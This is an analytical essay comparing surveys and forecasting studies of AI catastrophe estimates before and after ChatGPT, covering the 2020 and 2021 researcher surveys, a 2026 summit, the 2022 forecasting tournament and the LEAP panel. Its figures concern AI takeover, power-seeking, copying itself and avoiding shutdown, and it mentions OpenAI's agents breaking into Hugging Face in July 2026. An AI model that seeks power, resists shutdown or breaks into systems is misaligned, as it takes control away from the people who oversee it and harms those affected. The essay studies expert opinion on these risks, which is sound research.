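Nobody seems to have asked a broad group of AI safety researchers the same question about catastrophe before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. In May 2023, AI Impacts knew of only two surveys of AI safety and governance experts, both from before ChatGPT, and the most useful survey since then asked about a different event. A repeated survey would have been useful because safety researchers study whether people can steer AI systems, so they should have been among the first to lower their estimates if ChatGPT and its successors were good evidence that catastrophe is less likely. They also had more room to lower their estimates, which started out higher than those of most machine learning researchers.

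### Two surveys from before ChatGPT

In August 2020 Alexis Carlier, Sam Clarke and Jonas Schuett wrote to 135 researchers who worked on AI safety or governance, and 75 of them (56%) replied. Their *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* reports how likely respondents thought various scenarios were to be the cause if AI brought about an existential catastrophe. The questionnaire also asked how likely such a catastrophe was, and one of the organisers reported those results separately. The median estimate was 10% and the mean 23% for a catastrophe at any time, and 5% and 12% for one within the next 50 years.

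Rob Bensinger, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), ran the other survey from 3 to 26 May 2021. He sent it to MIRI's research team and to people who had recently left OpenAI. He also asked contacts at OpenAI, DeepMind, two university research centres and the funder Open Philanthropy to pass it on to colleagues who worked on long-term AI topics. The survey reached about 117 people, and 44 of them (38%) replied.

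Bensinger asked how likely the future was to be drastically less valuable than it could have been, for either of two reasons. If the reason was that humanity hadn't done enough technical safety research, the median answer was 20% and the mean about 30%. If it was that AI systems didn't do what the people deploying them intended, the median was 30% and the mean about 40%. Answers to the question about intentions depended heavily on where people worked:

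| Respondents | Median | Mean |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MIRI | 70% | 80% |
| OpenAI | 26% | 21% |
| All who named an employer other than MIRI | 26% | 28% |
| No employer named | 35% | 45% |
| Everyone | 30% | 40% |

Only five respondents said they worked at MIRI, but without them the overall mean would have been about 35%.

Technical researchers may have been more worried than strategy and governance researchers. Among respondents from the research organisations, 10 of the 15 technical researchers gave more than 10% on the question about too little safety research, compared with one of the four others, though four people are too few to show much.

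Bensinger had predicted in 2017 that at least 80% of safety researchers at these organisations would assign a similar claim a probability above 10%. In 2021, 11 of 19 (58%) did. He thought this partly reflected changes in the field since 2017, though he accepted that his prediction might have been wrong from the start. With only 19 people, the gap could also conceivably be due to chance. If estimates had fallen, they did so before ChatGPT was released.

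### Why the two surveys disagreed

The median estimate of the chance of catastrophe at any time was 10% in Carlier, Clarke and Schuett's August 2020 survey and 30% nine months later on Bensinger's question about intentions. Bensinger's median was higher even though his question covered fewer causes. It included only systems that failed to do what their deployers wanted, while Carlier, Clarke and Schuett also counted deliberate misuse and wars that AI made worse.

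The gap is partly due to MIRI staff, who made up 5 of the 27 people who named an employer in Bensinger's survey but only 1 of 43 in the earlier one. Even so, the median among Bensinger's respondents from other organisations was 26%.

The answer format may also have affected the results. Bensinger let people type any number, while the 2020 questionnaire offered a list that began at 0.0001%. The list had fourteen options below 10% and two above 90%, which could have suggested that low answers were normal. Bensinger's respondents may also have known that he was a pessimist.

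His wording also left a lot of room for interpretation. One respondent answered 50% to the question about intentions but said that their answer would be more like 15% on the most plausible narrow reading. Another answered 56% but said that it would be 38% on the literal wording. The same person's answer could therefore vary with the reading by as much as many of the changes of mind that a later survey would be meant to detect.

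Some respondents may also have been reluctant to report high estimates. One person who took the 2020 survey recalled feeling uneasy about giving 65% to outcomes that they expected respected colleagues to put at 10%. They gave the 65% anyway, but others may not have. After 2023, when Hinton and Bengio were publicly warning about extinction, a high answer was probably less embarrassing. This could have raised reported estimates without any change in what people privately believed, and so could have hidden a real fall in private estimates.

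### The estimate that most researchers had already lowered

Only the 2020 survey directly measured how many safety researchers had lowered their estimates. Of its respondents, 69% said they now thought the "Superintelligence" scenario less likely than they had in their first year in the field. In this scenario, named after Bostrom's book, a single AI system with goals hostile to humanity quickly becomes capable of taking over the world.

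The 69% had not necessarily become less worried about AI. *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* points out that respondents may have come to think that other catastrophes would happen first. Most of the other scenarios had become prominent only in the previous four years or so. Suppose someone entered the field with a total estimate of 10%, of which 8 points came from "Superintelligence". By 2020 they might have given that scenario 1.5 points and the others 8.5. They would truthfully report a lower estimate for "Superintelligence", even though their total was still 10%.

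The result is a reason for caution about later testimony. A researcher who says in 2024 that a sudden takeover by one hostile machine looks less plausible than it once did may be describing a change that most of the field had made before ChatGPT. People also had to remember their earlier views, which few had probably written down as numbers.

The scenarios also show how much reassurance steerable models could have offered. The survey asked about five:

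- one hostile superintelligence
- many AI systems that seek influence and then fail catastrophically
- AI systems that pursue easily measured goals instead of what people care about
- a war that AI makes worse
- deliberate misuse

Assuming some AI catastrophe happens, the median respondent gave the first three, which all involve misaligned AI, a combined probability of 50%. If a researcher's overall estimate was 10%, half of it from misaligned AI, and ChatGPT persuaded them that misalignment was only half as dangerous as they had thought, their estimate would fall to 7.5%. The part from other causes would stay the same or rise, since a model that follows instructions is also more useful to someone who wants to misuse it.

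The researchers had little confidence in their answers. The median respondent rated their confidence at 2 on a scale from 0 (answers picked at random) to 6 (as certain as one is about the odds of a fair die).

### Forum readers between 2022 and 2023

In October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out, people interested in AI risk answered a survey about both probabilities and dates. The organiser published the raw answers, which would make a good baseline, but there doesn't seem to have been a second round.

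LessWrong, a forum that hosts much of the debate about AI safety, surveys its readers roughly every year. *2022 Survey Results* and the results for 2023 both include an item called "P(Global Catastrophic Risk)", about a catastrophe, whether caused by AI or something else, that wipes out more than 90% of humanity before 2100.

| | 2022 | 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number of answers | 161 | 493 |
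| Lower quartile | 30% | 30% |
| Median | 70% | 65% |
| Upper quartile | 88% | 80% |
| Mean | 59.2% | 57.6% |

The mean fell by 1.6 points, with a margin of error of almost six, so this apparent small fall in worry could easily be due to chance.

A more serious problem is that the item's name suggests the probability of a catastrophe, but its text describes the probability that humanity reaches 2100 *without* one. The organiser noticed the mismatch while analysing the 2023 answers. If all respondents followed the text and gave their chance of survival, the median risk rose from 30% to 35%, but if they all went by the name, it fell from 70% to 65%.

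Some readers probably went by the name and others by the text, so their changes of mind would partly cancel out in the average. If a third went by the name and the rest by the text, a six-point change in everyone's worry would move the mean by only two points. The census therefore doesn't show whether readers became more or less worried, and it could have missed a moderate change in either direction.

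The 2022 answers may have come after ChatGPT's release. LessWrong's *Surveys*, an index of posts on the subject, dates a proposal for that year's census to 7 November 2022, about three weeks before the release. Of the 186 respondents, 172 answered within a week of the census opening, so if it opened a few weeks after the proposal, nearly all of them could have answered after the release.

The respondents also changed. About 65% of those who answered the relevant question in 2023 had never taken an earlier LessWrong census. Most respondents weren't safety researchers, since fewer than one in five in both years worked on or studied AI of any kind.

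### The 2026 summit

The best recent figures come from the Summit on Existential Security, a small event that the Centre for Effective Altruism runs for people it considers leaders in reducing existential risk. In February 2026 the organisers asked attendees for "the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". They published the answers of the 59 who agreed to share them.

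The median answer was 25% and the mean was 34%. The middle half of the answers lay between 14% and 50%, nine people (15%) gave 70% or more, and nobody gave less than 5%. Since the lower quartile was 14%, at least about three-quarters of respondents must have given 10% or more, roughly twice the 38% who did so on ESPAI's general question in 2023.

The question doesn't mention AI, though most attendees probably had it in mind. One attendee thought full extinction fairly hard to cause and said most of their probability came from downstream effects of technology, such as nuclear war after a collapse of civilisation.

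Attendees also disagreed about what disempowerment meant. One didn't count futures in which human preferences still had a major influence, even if humans as they exist today were gone. Another put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of disempowerment, which they thought might not be bad.

One safety researcher's comments on the results show how much the choice of event matters. He put the chance of an AI takeover within ten years at about 35%, and mostly agreed with his colleague Ryan Greenblatt that a takeover would lead to literal extinction about a quarter of the time. Multiplying the two gives roughly a 9% chance of extinction.

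The organisers also asked when there would be a 50% chance of AGI, which they defined as AI that could do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than people. The median answer was 2033. People with earlier dates tended to give higher risks, with a correlation of −0.25 between the year and the risk. This weak relationship accounts for about 6% of the variation in risk estimates and, with 59 people, falls just short of statistical significance. Someone whose AGI date was one standard deviation later than average would be expected to give a risk about six percentage points lower.

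The 2100 deadline can't explain much of that correlation. Every attendee's 50% date fell between 2027 and 2045, so even the latest left 55 years for a catastrophe to happen. If the correlation is real, a more likely explanation is that people who expect AGI soon think there is too little time to make it safe, or that general pessimism affects both answers. The correlation also compares different people at one time, so it doesn't show that an attendee who brought their date forward by five years would have raised their risk estimate.

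### Wanting to spend less on misaligned AI

Summit attendees rated whether people working on existential risk should put more or fewer resources into various problems, on a scale from −2 ("much less") to +2 ("much more"). Takeover by misaligned AI scored −0.14, slightly toward less, which looks like evidence that attendees felt reassured. Takeover by humans using AI, for example to set up a permanent authoritarian state, scored +0.78, and 43 of the 59 attendees wanted more work on it.

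The question behind the −0.14 was about changes "on the current margin", meaning what to do with the next bit of money or effort, so the result does not show that attendees lowered their estimates. An attendee could think misaligned AI is the most likely cause of extinction and also think that it already gets most of the field's attention. One wrote that all the problems deserved much more support and that their own answers mainly reflected which ones were neglected.

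A critic of the survey suggested another reason for the negative score. Some attendees may have imagined a fixed budget, which meant they had to give less to some problems in order to give more to others, while other attendees asked for more for every problem.

Preferences also differed by timeline, which the average doesn't show. Attendees who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards more work on misaligned AI, while those who expected it later leaned clearly towards less. Those with later dates also tended to give slightly lower risk estimates, so being less worried may explain part of their preference. But the organisers didn't ask separately about the probability of a misaligned takeover, so there is no way to check.

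Surveys of effective altruists have the same limitation. A commenter on *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, who had data from a larger survey, reported that AI risk and biosecurity were the top priorities among people who worked for effective altruist organisations. AI risk could remain a top priority even if everyone halved their estimate of how likely an AI catastrophe is.

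The essays that attendees wrote for the summit deal more directly with steerability. Some attendees thought alignment could be solvable and that developers had largely dealt with the worrying signs in models trained by reinforcement learning. Others thought current models were meaningfully misaligned, in ways that would be existentially dangerous if the models were more capable. So more than three years after ChatGPT's release, safety leaders still disagreed about the argument that had reassured some people at the time.

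### The dispute over who was invited

Several people objected to the organisers' description of the respondents as leaders and key thinkers in AI safety. One critic said that the Centre had chosen people partly because they already agreed with one cluster of ideas, given them essays by some of its most prominent proponents, then polled them and presented the result as the field's view. He guessed that people in this cluster did about 30% of the thinking on existential risk and AI safety.

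An organiser accepted that the event selected for a certain outlook but thought the critic overstated the essays' influence, because attendees' votes soon determined which essays were most visible and many people had probably answered the survey before reading any. The reply is fairly convincing about the essays, which mostly concerned priorities anyway, but it does less to answer the complaint about invitations.

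Another researcher named five groups outside the cluster: people around MIRI, campaigners for a pause in AI development, academic machine learning researchers, people who study interactions among many AI systems and societies, and people around Anthropic. An attendee replied that about two and a half of the five were decently represented. The researcher was more bothered that a gathering of this size averages the views of a few real leaders with those of many other people. He thought a better test was whether the organisers had invited each group's strongest critics of the consensus, and he guessed that the summit would score in the middle.

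Some of the missing people would have raised the summit's mean estimate, and others would have lowered it. Ten more attendees at 80%, the MIRI average in Bensinger's survey, would have raised the mean from 34% to 41%, while ten at 10% would have lowered it to 31%. Another commenter pointed out that people who think AGI is far away are less likely to become safety leaders, and that those who worry mainly about present-day harms tend to call themselves AI ethicists and would be unlikely to attend.

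### Comparing 2026 with 2020 and 2021

Here are the estimates side by side:

| Survey | Event | Median | Mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Carlier, Clarke and Schuett, August 2020 | Existential catastrophe due to AI, at any time | 10% | 23% |
| The same | Existential catastrophe due to AI within 50 years | 5% | 12% |
| Bensinger, May 2021 | Future drastically worse because AI systems don't do what deployers intended | 30% | 40% |
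| Summit, February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, from any cause | 25% | 34% |

The mean estimate at the summit was six points lower than in 2021 but eleven points higher than in 2020, so whether safety researchers seem to have become less worried depends on the starting year. If answers varied as much in the earlier surveys as at the summit, the fall since 2021 has a margin of error of nearly ten points and could be chance. The rise since 2020 is harder to put down to chance, but the 2020 survey used the list of mostly low options, and the summit question wasn't limited to AI.

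Earlier expected dates for AGI could explain some of the rise. In 2020 the mean estimate for the next 50 years was 12%, about half the 23% for any time, so respondents expected much of the danger to come after 2070. By 2026, summit attendees expected AGI decades before the deadline in their question. If people had only come to expect AGI sooner, without thinking it more dangerous, the estimate with a deadline should have risen from 12% towards 23%, but the summit's mean was 34%. Either people had come to think AGI more dangerous, or the questions and the people surveyed differed too much for the comparison to work.

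The surveys sampled different people. Those in 2020 and 2021 went to staff at a list of organisations, one of which, Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, closed in 2024. The summit surveyed attendees at a single event, after the field had grown a great deal. If half of the 59 attendees had already been in the field in 2020 and still averaged 23%, the newcomers would have had to average 45% to produce the summit's mean. That wouldn't be absurd for people who changed careers because recent AI frightened them, and the higher mean would then come entirely from the change in who was surveyed.

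Surveys of safety researchers also miss people who leave the field. A safety researcher who stops worrying about extinction has a good reason to do something else, and then won't be invited to a summit on existential security. ESPAI can still reach machine learning researchers who stop worrying, because they have no such reason to leave their field. Suppose a hundred safety researchers all start at 30%, and twenty of them decide that language models are easy to steer, lower their estimates to 2% and find other jobs. The average of the original hundred falls to about 24%, but a survey of those still in the field will still give 30%. Nobody at the summit gave an answer close to Pope and Belrose's 1%, though their estimate was for extinction alone.

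Surveys of current safety researchers are therefore especially likely to miss large downward revisions. To find these revisions, someone would have to resurvey the people who answered in 2020 or 2021, including those who have since left the field, whose replies would be the most interesting. Bensinger removed the names from the answers he published, so he presumably had them. If individual answers typically moved by 20 points, the average would have to change by about six points or more to be distinguishable from chance, even if all 44 of his respondents replied.

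## Superforecasters and experts questioned before and after ChatGPT

Forecasting studies take up far more of people's time than surveys do. Participants spend weeks on the questions, write down their reasons and argue with people who disagree, and some of them answer again later. This makes the studies a good place to look for changed minds, but few of them have answers from both before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022:

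| Comparison | Earlier answers | Later answers | Same people? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, start and end | June 2022 | October 2022 | Yes, apart from dropouts |
| Good Judgment's study of Carlsmith's report | September 2022 | May 2023 | Partly |
| Debate between sceptical and concerned forecasters | April 2023 | May 2023 | Yes |
| Tournament and LEAP, on AI catastrophe | October 2022 | May to June 2026 | No |
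| LEAP, on AI's impact on society | Summer 2025 | April to May 2026 | Yes |

Only Good Judgment put questions about AI catastrophe to some of the same people on both sides of the release.

### The tournament of 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute held its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022, with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. Some of the experts worked on AI, and others on nuclear weapons, biological threats or existential risk in general. Over four stages, the participants made forecasts, discussed them in teams, revised them and read summaries that other teams had written.

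The organisers could not pay forecasters for being right about extinction, so for questions about the distant future they had participants predict each other's forecasts as well. They paid bonuses to people who did this accurately and wrote persuasive reasons. One superforecaster worried that this encouraged groupthink, because evidence that is hard to put into words doesn't help anyone predict what the group will say.

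These were the final medians for AI:

| Event caused by AI | Superforecasters | AI experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |
| Death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, by 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% |
| The same, by 2050 | 0.73% | 5% |
| The same, by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |

The experts' median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was about eight times the superforecasters', and their estimate for the death of a tenth of humanity was nearly six times as high. Months of argument did little to close the gap. *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that few participants changed their minds, even among the most active and despite the money offered for persuading others.

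Estimates changed slightly in the months before ChatGPT's release. One superforecaster who reviewed the published results noted that AI experts and superforecasters had ended up slightly closer together on AI risk, although the superforecasters had become more sceptical. The AI experts' estimates must therefore have fallen further than the superforecasters' did, and neither decline could have been a reaction to ChatGPT. The experts on existential risk in general moved in no clear direction.

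Participants have offered several explanations for why so few people changed their minds. Some blamed the reliance on written comments. One said they waited more than a week for replies, had forgotten their own reasoning by then, and never felt connected to their team of about a dozen mostly anonymous usernames. Another suspected that strong team identities had made people stubborn. Some people also made little effort. One participant had a teammate who said that humanity could not go extinct unless God decided to end the world, and another saw forecasters give an event a higher chance of happening by 2030 than by 2050.

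The experts also dropped out more often (about 51%, compared with 19% of the superforecasters), so the people still arguing in October leaned sceptical. The superforecaster who had gone through the results thought this had put mild peer pressure on the remaining AI experts. He counted only 27 AI experts among the people who answered the question about extinction from AI.

The experts weren't a random sample of their fields either. About 42% of them had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. One critic also pointed out that the background material listed seven earlier estimates of AI risk, four of which were exactly 5%. Experts who were unsure might have stayed close to that number. (The institute's separate experiment on lay people shows that the presentation of a question can have an enormous effect on answers about extinction.)

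### Superforecasters on Carlsmith's premises

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, had its forecasters review Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI, in which he had estimated a 5% risk of an existential catastrophe by 2070. In September 2022, 21 superforecasters, ten of them with expertise in AI, worked through the report's six premises individually. Good Judgment then moved the questions to a platform where the forecasters could challenge one another as a team, and other superforecasters joined. In May 2023 it reopened the questions for a final round of updates.

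Each premise assumes that the ones above it are true. The bottom row multiplies the six medians:

| | September 2022 | May 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People can build the relevant kind of AI by 2070 | 67.5% | 80% |
| They have strong incentives to build it | 85% | 90% |
| Safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe but attractive ones | 50% | 58% |
| Some unsafe systems seek power in very damaging ways | 30% | 25% |
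| This permanently disempowers humanity | 13.5% | 5% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 76.5% | 40% |
| **Median of the forecasters' own totals** | 0.3% | 1% |
| **Product of the six medians** | 0.9% | 0.2% |

The forecasters' own estimates of the total risk more than tripled, while the product of their median estimates for the premises fell by about three-quarters. Some mismatch is normal, because multiplying medians doesn't generally give the median of the products, but here the two methods show the risk moving in opposite directions.

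This is partly because some forecasters gave totals that didn't follow from their premises. One answered 15% in September, although their probabilities for the six steps multiply to 0.4%. Another gave the total as "20% or around 0%". Some may have thought that splitting an argument into six steps makes any conclusion look too unlikely, and so trusted their overall impression more.

Steerable language models should have affected the third premise most. If ChatGPT and GPT-4 had persuaded superforecasters that safe AI is easy to build, their median estimate for it should have fallen, but it rose by eight points. The estimates that fell were for later premises, about how much damage a misbehaving system could do and whether people would stop it. This looks more like confidence in humanity's ability to respond than confidence that AI systems will do what their makers want.

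But we can't tell from the study how many people revised their estimates, because the two columns cover different groups. The newcomers could account for the whole rise in the total. Adding eight people who answered 1.2% to the 18 reviewers who gave an exact total in September would have raised the median from 0.3% to 1%, even if no reviewer changed an answer. The May medians also use each person's latest forecast, some of which may date from before ChatGPT. And the people who updated had spent time arguing with other superforecasters, which could have changed their minds even without any new release from OpenAI.

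In May 2023 the group also put the chance of AGI by 2070 at 40%. If AGI did arrive by then, they saw a 6% chance that losing control of it would lead to extinction or drastically curtail humanity's potential by 2200. Multiplying the two gives 2.4%, more than double their 1% estimate for 2070. Superforecasters' risk estimates therefore look low partly because they expected any trouble to come later.

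### Sceptics and concerned experts in spring 2023

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes an attempt to get people with opposing views of AI risk to understand each other. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 "concerned" participants, all experts on relevant subjects. Staff at the funder Open Philanthropy and other people in the effective altruism movement had recommended the concerned group. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

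The researchers defined an existential catastrophe as either extinction or an "unrecoverable collapse", meaning a world economy smaller than $1 trillion a year, or a population below one million, for at least a million years. This definition excludes a future in which an AI rules permanently over billions of fairly prosperous people.

| Median estimate of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 | Start | End |
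| --- | --- | --- |
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% |

The concerned group's estimate fell by a fifth, or five percentage points, while the other group's rose by a fifth. The two remained far apart because the concerned group had started 250 times higher. Six of the 11 concerned participants lowered their estimates, a majority of this small group.

Argument doesn't seem to have been the main reason estimates changed. Many participants who changed theirs did not credit anything they had heard during the project. Three of the six concerned participants who became less worried said it was because policymakers and the public had started paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. They were reacting to new evidence about politics. GPT-4 alarmed other people, but it had similarly reassured the future employee of Britain's AI Safety Institute who went from 30%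 to 25%.

Participants gave both sets of answers after ChatGPT's release, so the 25% estimate already included any immediate reaction to it. The results would be the same whether their estimates had risen from 15% to 25% over the winter and then fallen halfway back, or had dropped from 40% to 25%.

The format probably doesn't explain the lack of agreement. The group was small, and its members had both written discussions and video calls, which a tournament participant had wished for. By the end, each side could summarise the other's arguments well. Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that most of the disagreement came from more fundamental differences between the two sides. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often been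 fatal to less intelligent ones.

The sceptics and the concerned participants mostly agreed that powerful AI was coming. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform humans at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. But the concerned expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the sceptics by 2450. Over the next thousand years, the sceptics saw a 30% chance of a very bad outcome from AI, such as extinction, the loss of half the population or widespread misery, not far below the concerned group's 40%.

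The project also measured which future events would change participants' minds. For the concerned, the most informative questions tended to be about alignment and alignment research, so good news about steerability could in principle have lowered their estimates. The sceptics cared more about lethal technologies and evidence of AI systems seeking power in harmful ways. Both groups cared whether independent testers would find, by 2030, that an AI had dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The researchers calculated that the answer would on average narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant from 22.7 points to about 21.5.

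Whether their peers would change their minds was also highly informative for both groups. The researchers think people treat a trusted colleague's change of view as a sign of surprising new information, though people may also just want to fit in. Either way, revisions could spread through a community in clusters. If ten people lowered their estimates after the same respected friend did, their revisions would not be ten independent reactions to ChatGPT.

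Here too, participants' answers depended on which event they were asked about. For the death of more than 60% of humanity within five years, the concerned participants' median was 32%. The sceptics' median was 1%, about eight times their estimate for an existential catastrophe. Several sceptics objected to the idea that they weren't worried. One called 1% "a high risk", and another thought the same policies were needed whether the chance of such a disaster was 1% or 25%.

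No one seems to have questioned these 22 people again. The sceptics had said that real demonstrations would move them more than theory, so their views after July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, would be particularly useful.

### Participants' own accounts, and Samotsvety

The institute published the tournament's results in July 2023, eight months after ChatGPT's release, and some participants responded with their current views. One had put the chance of extinction from AI at 22% during the tournament. They said they would now put it "significantly higher", probably in the 30s, though they hadn't built a new model. The results had hardly affected their view.

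The participant estimated the probability of the same event before and after ChatGPT, and the second estimate was higher. But the 22% was already about seven times the median AI expert's estimate and nearly 60 times the median superforecaster's, so other people may have reacted differently. The participant suspected that others had treated 10% as the highest respectable answer because the background material presented it as the pessimists' view. If so, some participants submitted estimates lower than the ones they privately held.

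A reader of the results also wanted an update and said they knew "a lot of people" whose estimates of doom had risen, or who now expected advanced AI sooner. Their claim has the same weakness as other public testimony.

In 2022, the superforecaster who analysed the movements during the tournament couldn't find evidence to persuade many of his fellow superforecasters that recent progress in AI was more than hype. A year later, he could point out that OpenAI seemed to put almost as much effort into suppressing its models' abilities, such as giving out recipes for napalm, as into making them powerful. This training also makes a chatbot look steerable, but he thought it could be cause for alarm about ChatGPT's successors because he saw it as a sign of how much they could do.

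He also thought the tournament was weaker evidence about AI risk than later changes in the opinions of leading researchers such as Hinton and Bengio. The spring collaboration's result about peers suggests that other forecasters may have reasoned the same way.

Some strong forecasters started from higher estimates than the tournament's. In September 2022, Samotsvety, a small team with an excellent record in forecasting competitions, gave a combined estimate of 25% for a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100. That is almost 12 times the superforecasters' median for AI killing a tenth of humanity, though a takeover might kill far fewer people. A team member warned readers not to overestimate the precision of such numbers.

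A commenter on the tournament's results said that Samotsvety had done especially well in recent public contests and was also more worried about AI than the average superforecaster. Samotsvety is only one team, but its view shows that people with good forecasting records don't all think the risk is tiny. It doesn't appear to have published a second combined estimate for the same event, so its 25% can't be compared with a later figure.

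### The short-range forecasts that came due

By the middle of 2025, the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known, and the institute could check who had been right. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall. On AI, both had underestimated progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group had assigned to what actually happened:

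| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best AI score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Best AI score on MMLU, exam questions from many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Best AI score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| **Average** | **9.7%** | **24.6%** |

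Forecasts of cost show a similar pattern. The median superforecaster expected the most expensive AI training run by 2024 to cost $35 million, and the median expert expected $65 million. OpenAI seems to have spent about $60 million on GPT-4.

These results are a good reason for superforecasters to raise their estimates somewhat, since faster progress should increase a probability with a deadline. The tournament even makes it possible to estimate by how much. In a follow-up question, superforecasters put extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.225%, but at 1% on the assumption that AGI or a comparably transformative AI would arrive by 2070. If those answers were consistent, they gave such an arrival at most a 22.5% chance:

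0.225% ÷ 1% = 22.5%

A superforecaster who became certain that it would happen should therefore raise their estimate only to 1%, unless they also reconsidered how dangerous the machines would be. That is a third of the AI experts' 3%, so different beliefs about the speed of progress can't account for most of the difference between the groups. This fits the spring collaboration, where sceptics and concerned participants had nearly the same expectations about powerful AI by 2100.

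The experts were less wrong than the superforecasters about AI progress, and some people will want to trust them more about danger for that reason. The four benchmark results strongly favour the experts' view of progress. If the results were independent, someone who began with equal confidence in both groups' views of progress would now prefer the experts' view by about 65 to 1. Those odds are far too high because the results aren't independent, since one much better model raises every score.

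When the Forecasting Research Institute compared individual participants, it found no significant correlation between accuracy on the short-range questions and estimates of any long-range risk. This test isn't decisive, because many of the 38 questions had nothing to do with AI. Some were about subjects such as the cost of hydrogen and the capture of carbon dioxide, where both groups expected too much progress, the experts more so. Being right about language models may therefore have counted for little in a person's overall score.

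The questions in the accuracy check were about what AI systems could do. A model can score highly in mathematics whether or not it obeys its users, so the check doesn't support lowering an estimate on the grounds that AI has turned out to be steerable.

### The catastrophe question in 2026

LEAP, the institute's standing panel, surveys its members monthly, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* says the project is planned to run for three years. In May and June 2026, LEAP asked its members a question about AI catastrophe that closely matched the tournament's, with the same threshold of 10% of humanity within five years and the same three deadlines.

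The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives the LEAP experts' overall medians, and *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives their answers on the assumption that AI progress up to 2030 is slow or rapid:

| AI kills more than 10% of humanity | AI experts, 2022 | LEAP experts, 2026 | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
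| By 2030 | 0.35% | 0.3% | 0.08% | 1% |
| By 2050 | 5% | 2% | 1% | 5% |
| By 2100 | 12% | 5% | 2% | 10% |

Experts' estimates for 2100 appear to have fallen by more than half after ChatGPT. No other group's overall estimate of catastrophe fell by as many points in these comparisons, so the table appears to strongly support the claim that lowered estimates were typical. Even assuming rapid progress, the 2026 experts gave a slightly lower median for 2100 than the 2022 experts had given without any assumption about progress.

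The fall may well come from a difference in who answered. The tournament recruited people willing to spend months discussing the end of the world, and many had links to effective altruism. LEAP recruited leading scientists, people in industry, economists and policy researchers, and asked them about robots, jobs and cybercrime as well as catastrophes. The 2022 median is also imprecise because it comes from only 27 answers. Its margin of error runs from roughly the 8th-lowest answer to the 20th, which covers almost half the group.

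The estimates for catastrophes of every kind also suggest that the tournament's experts and LEAP's experts were different sorts of people. In the tournament, the median expert put the chance of any catastrophe on this scale by 2100 at 20%. For LEAP's experts it was 10%, close to the 9% that superforecasters had given in 2022. If the only change had been the seven-point drop in the AI estimate, the total would have been about 13%. Subtracting medians is imprecise, so the remaining three points are a rough figure, but they suggest that LEAP's experts were also less worried about other dangers. ChatGPT would not explain less worry about a danger such as an engineered pandemic. A difference in who was sampled could, because the tournament's organisers had found that people who gave high estimates for one risk tended to give high estimates for others. A sample with fewer generally pessimistic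 people would therefore give lower estimates for every risk.

The estimates for 2030 hardly changed, although nearly half of the time until then had passed without a catastrophe. If the 2022 experts had spread their 0.35% risk evenly over the years, about 0.2% would have remained by June 2026, so an estimate of 0.3% would be a rise. But they probably expected most of the danger towards the end of the decade, when AI would be more capable, and in that case an estimate of about 0.3% would be expected.

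Forecasters' written reasons don't suggest that steerability influenced their estimates. Optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress raises the risk by leaving governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt protective measures before a larger one killed a tenth of humanity.

One critic of LEAP complained that even its "slow" scenario described something close to AGI, but the institute describes the scenario's AI as a capable assistant to human workers. Panellists who read the scenario as the critic did would have given higher answers for slow progress. An early report on the panel also treated guesses about which scenario other panellists would choose as probabilities of the scenarios themselves, and the institute corrected it after complaints. Neither problem affects the overall medians.

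The institute's summary gives only the experts' medians for AI catastrophe, so there is no similar pair of estimates for superforecasters. It does report both groups' estimates for a much smaller disaster, in which AI kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median superforecaster thought this 70% likely and the median expert 62%. In 2022 the superforecasters had been less worried than the experts about AI catastrophe, but by 2026 they took the risk of lesser harm seriously.

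The institute now also collects forecasts from AI models. On 10 September 2026, the median forecast of four leading models for roughly the same catastrophe was 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. The 2100 figure is almost exactly what the AI experts forecast in 2022, but it can't replace a repeat of the tournament. It doesn't show whether any of the original forecasters changed their estimates, and the models' training data may have included the tournament's results.

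### Superforecasters' changed view of AI's impact

When LEAP repeated its question about the size of AI's impact on society by 2040, the superforecasters' mean rose about twice as much as the experts'. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* also reports which level of impact each person thought most likely. In 2025, superforecasters most often chose a "technology of the decade", comparable to credit cards. By 2026, they most often chose a "technology of the century", comparable to electricity.

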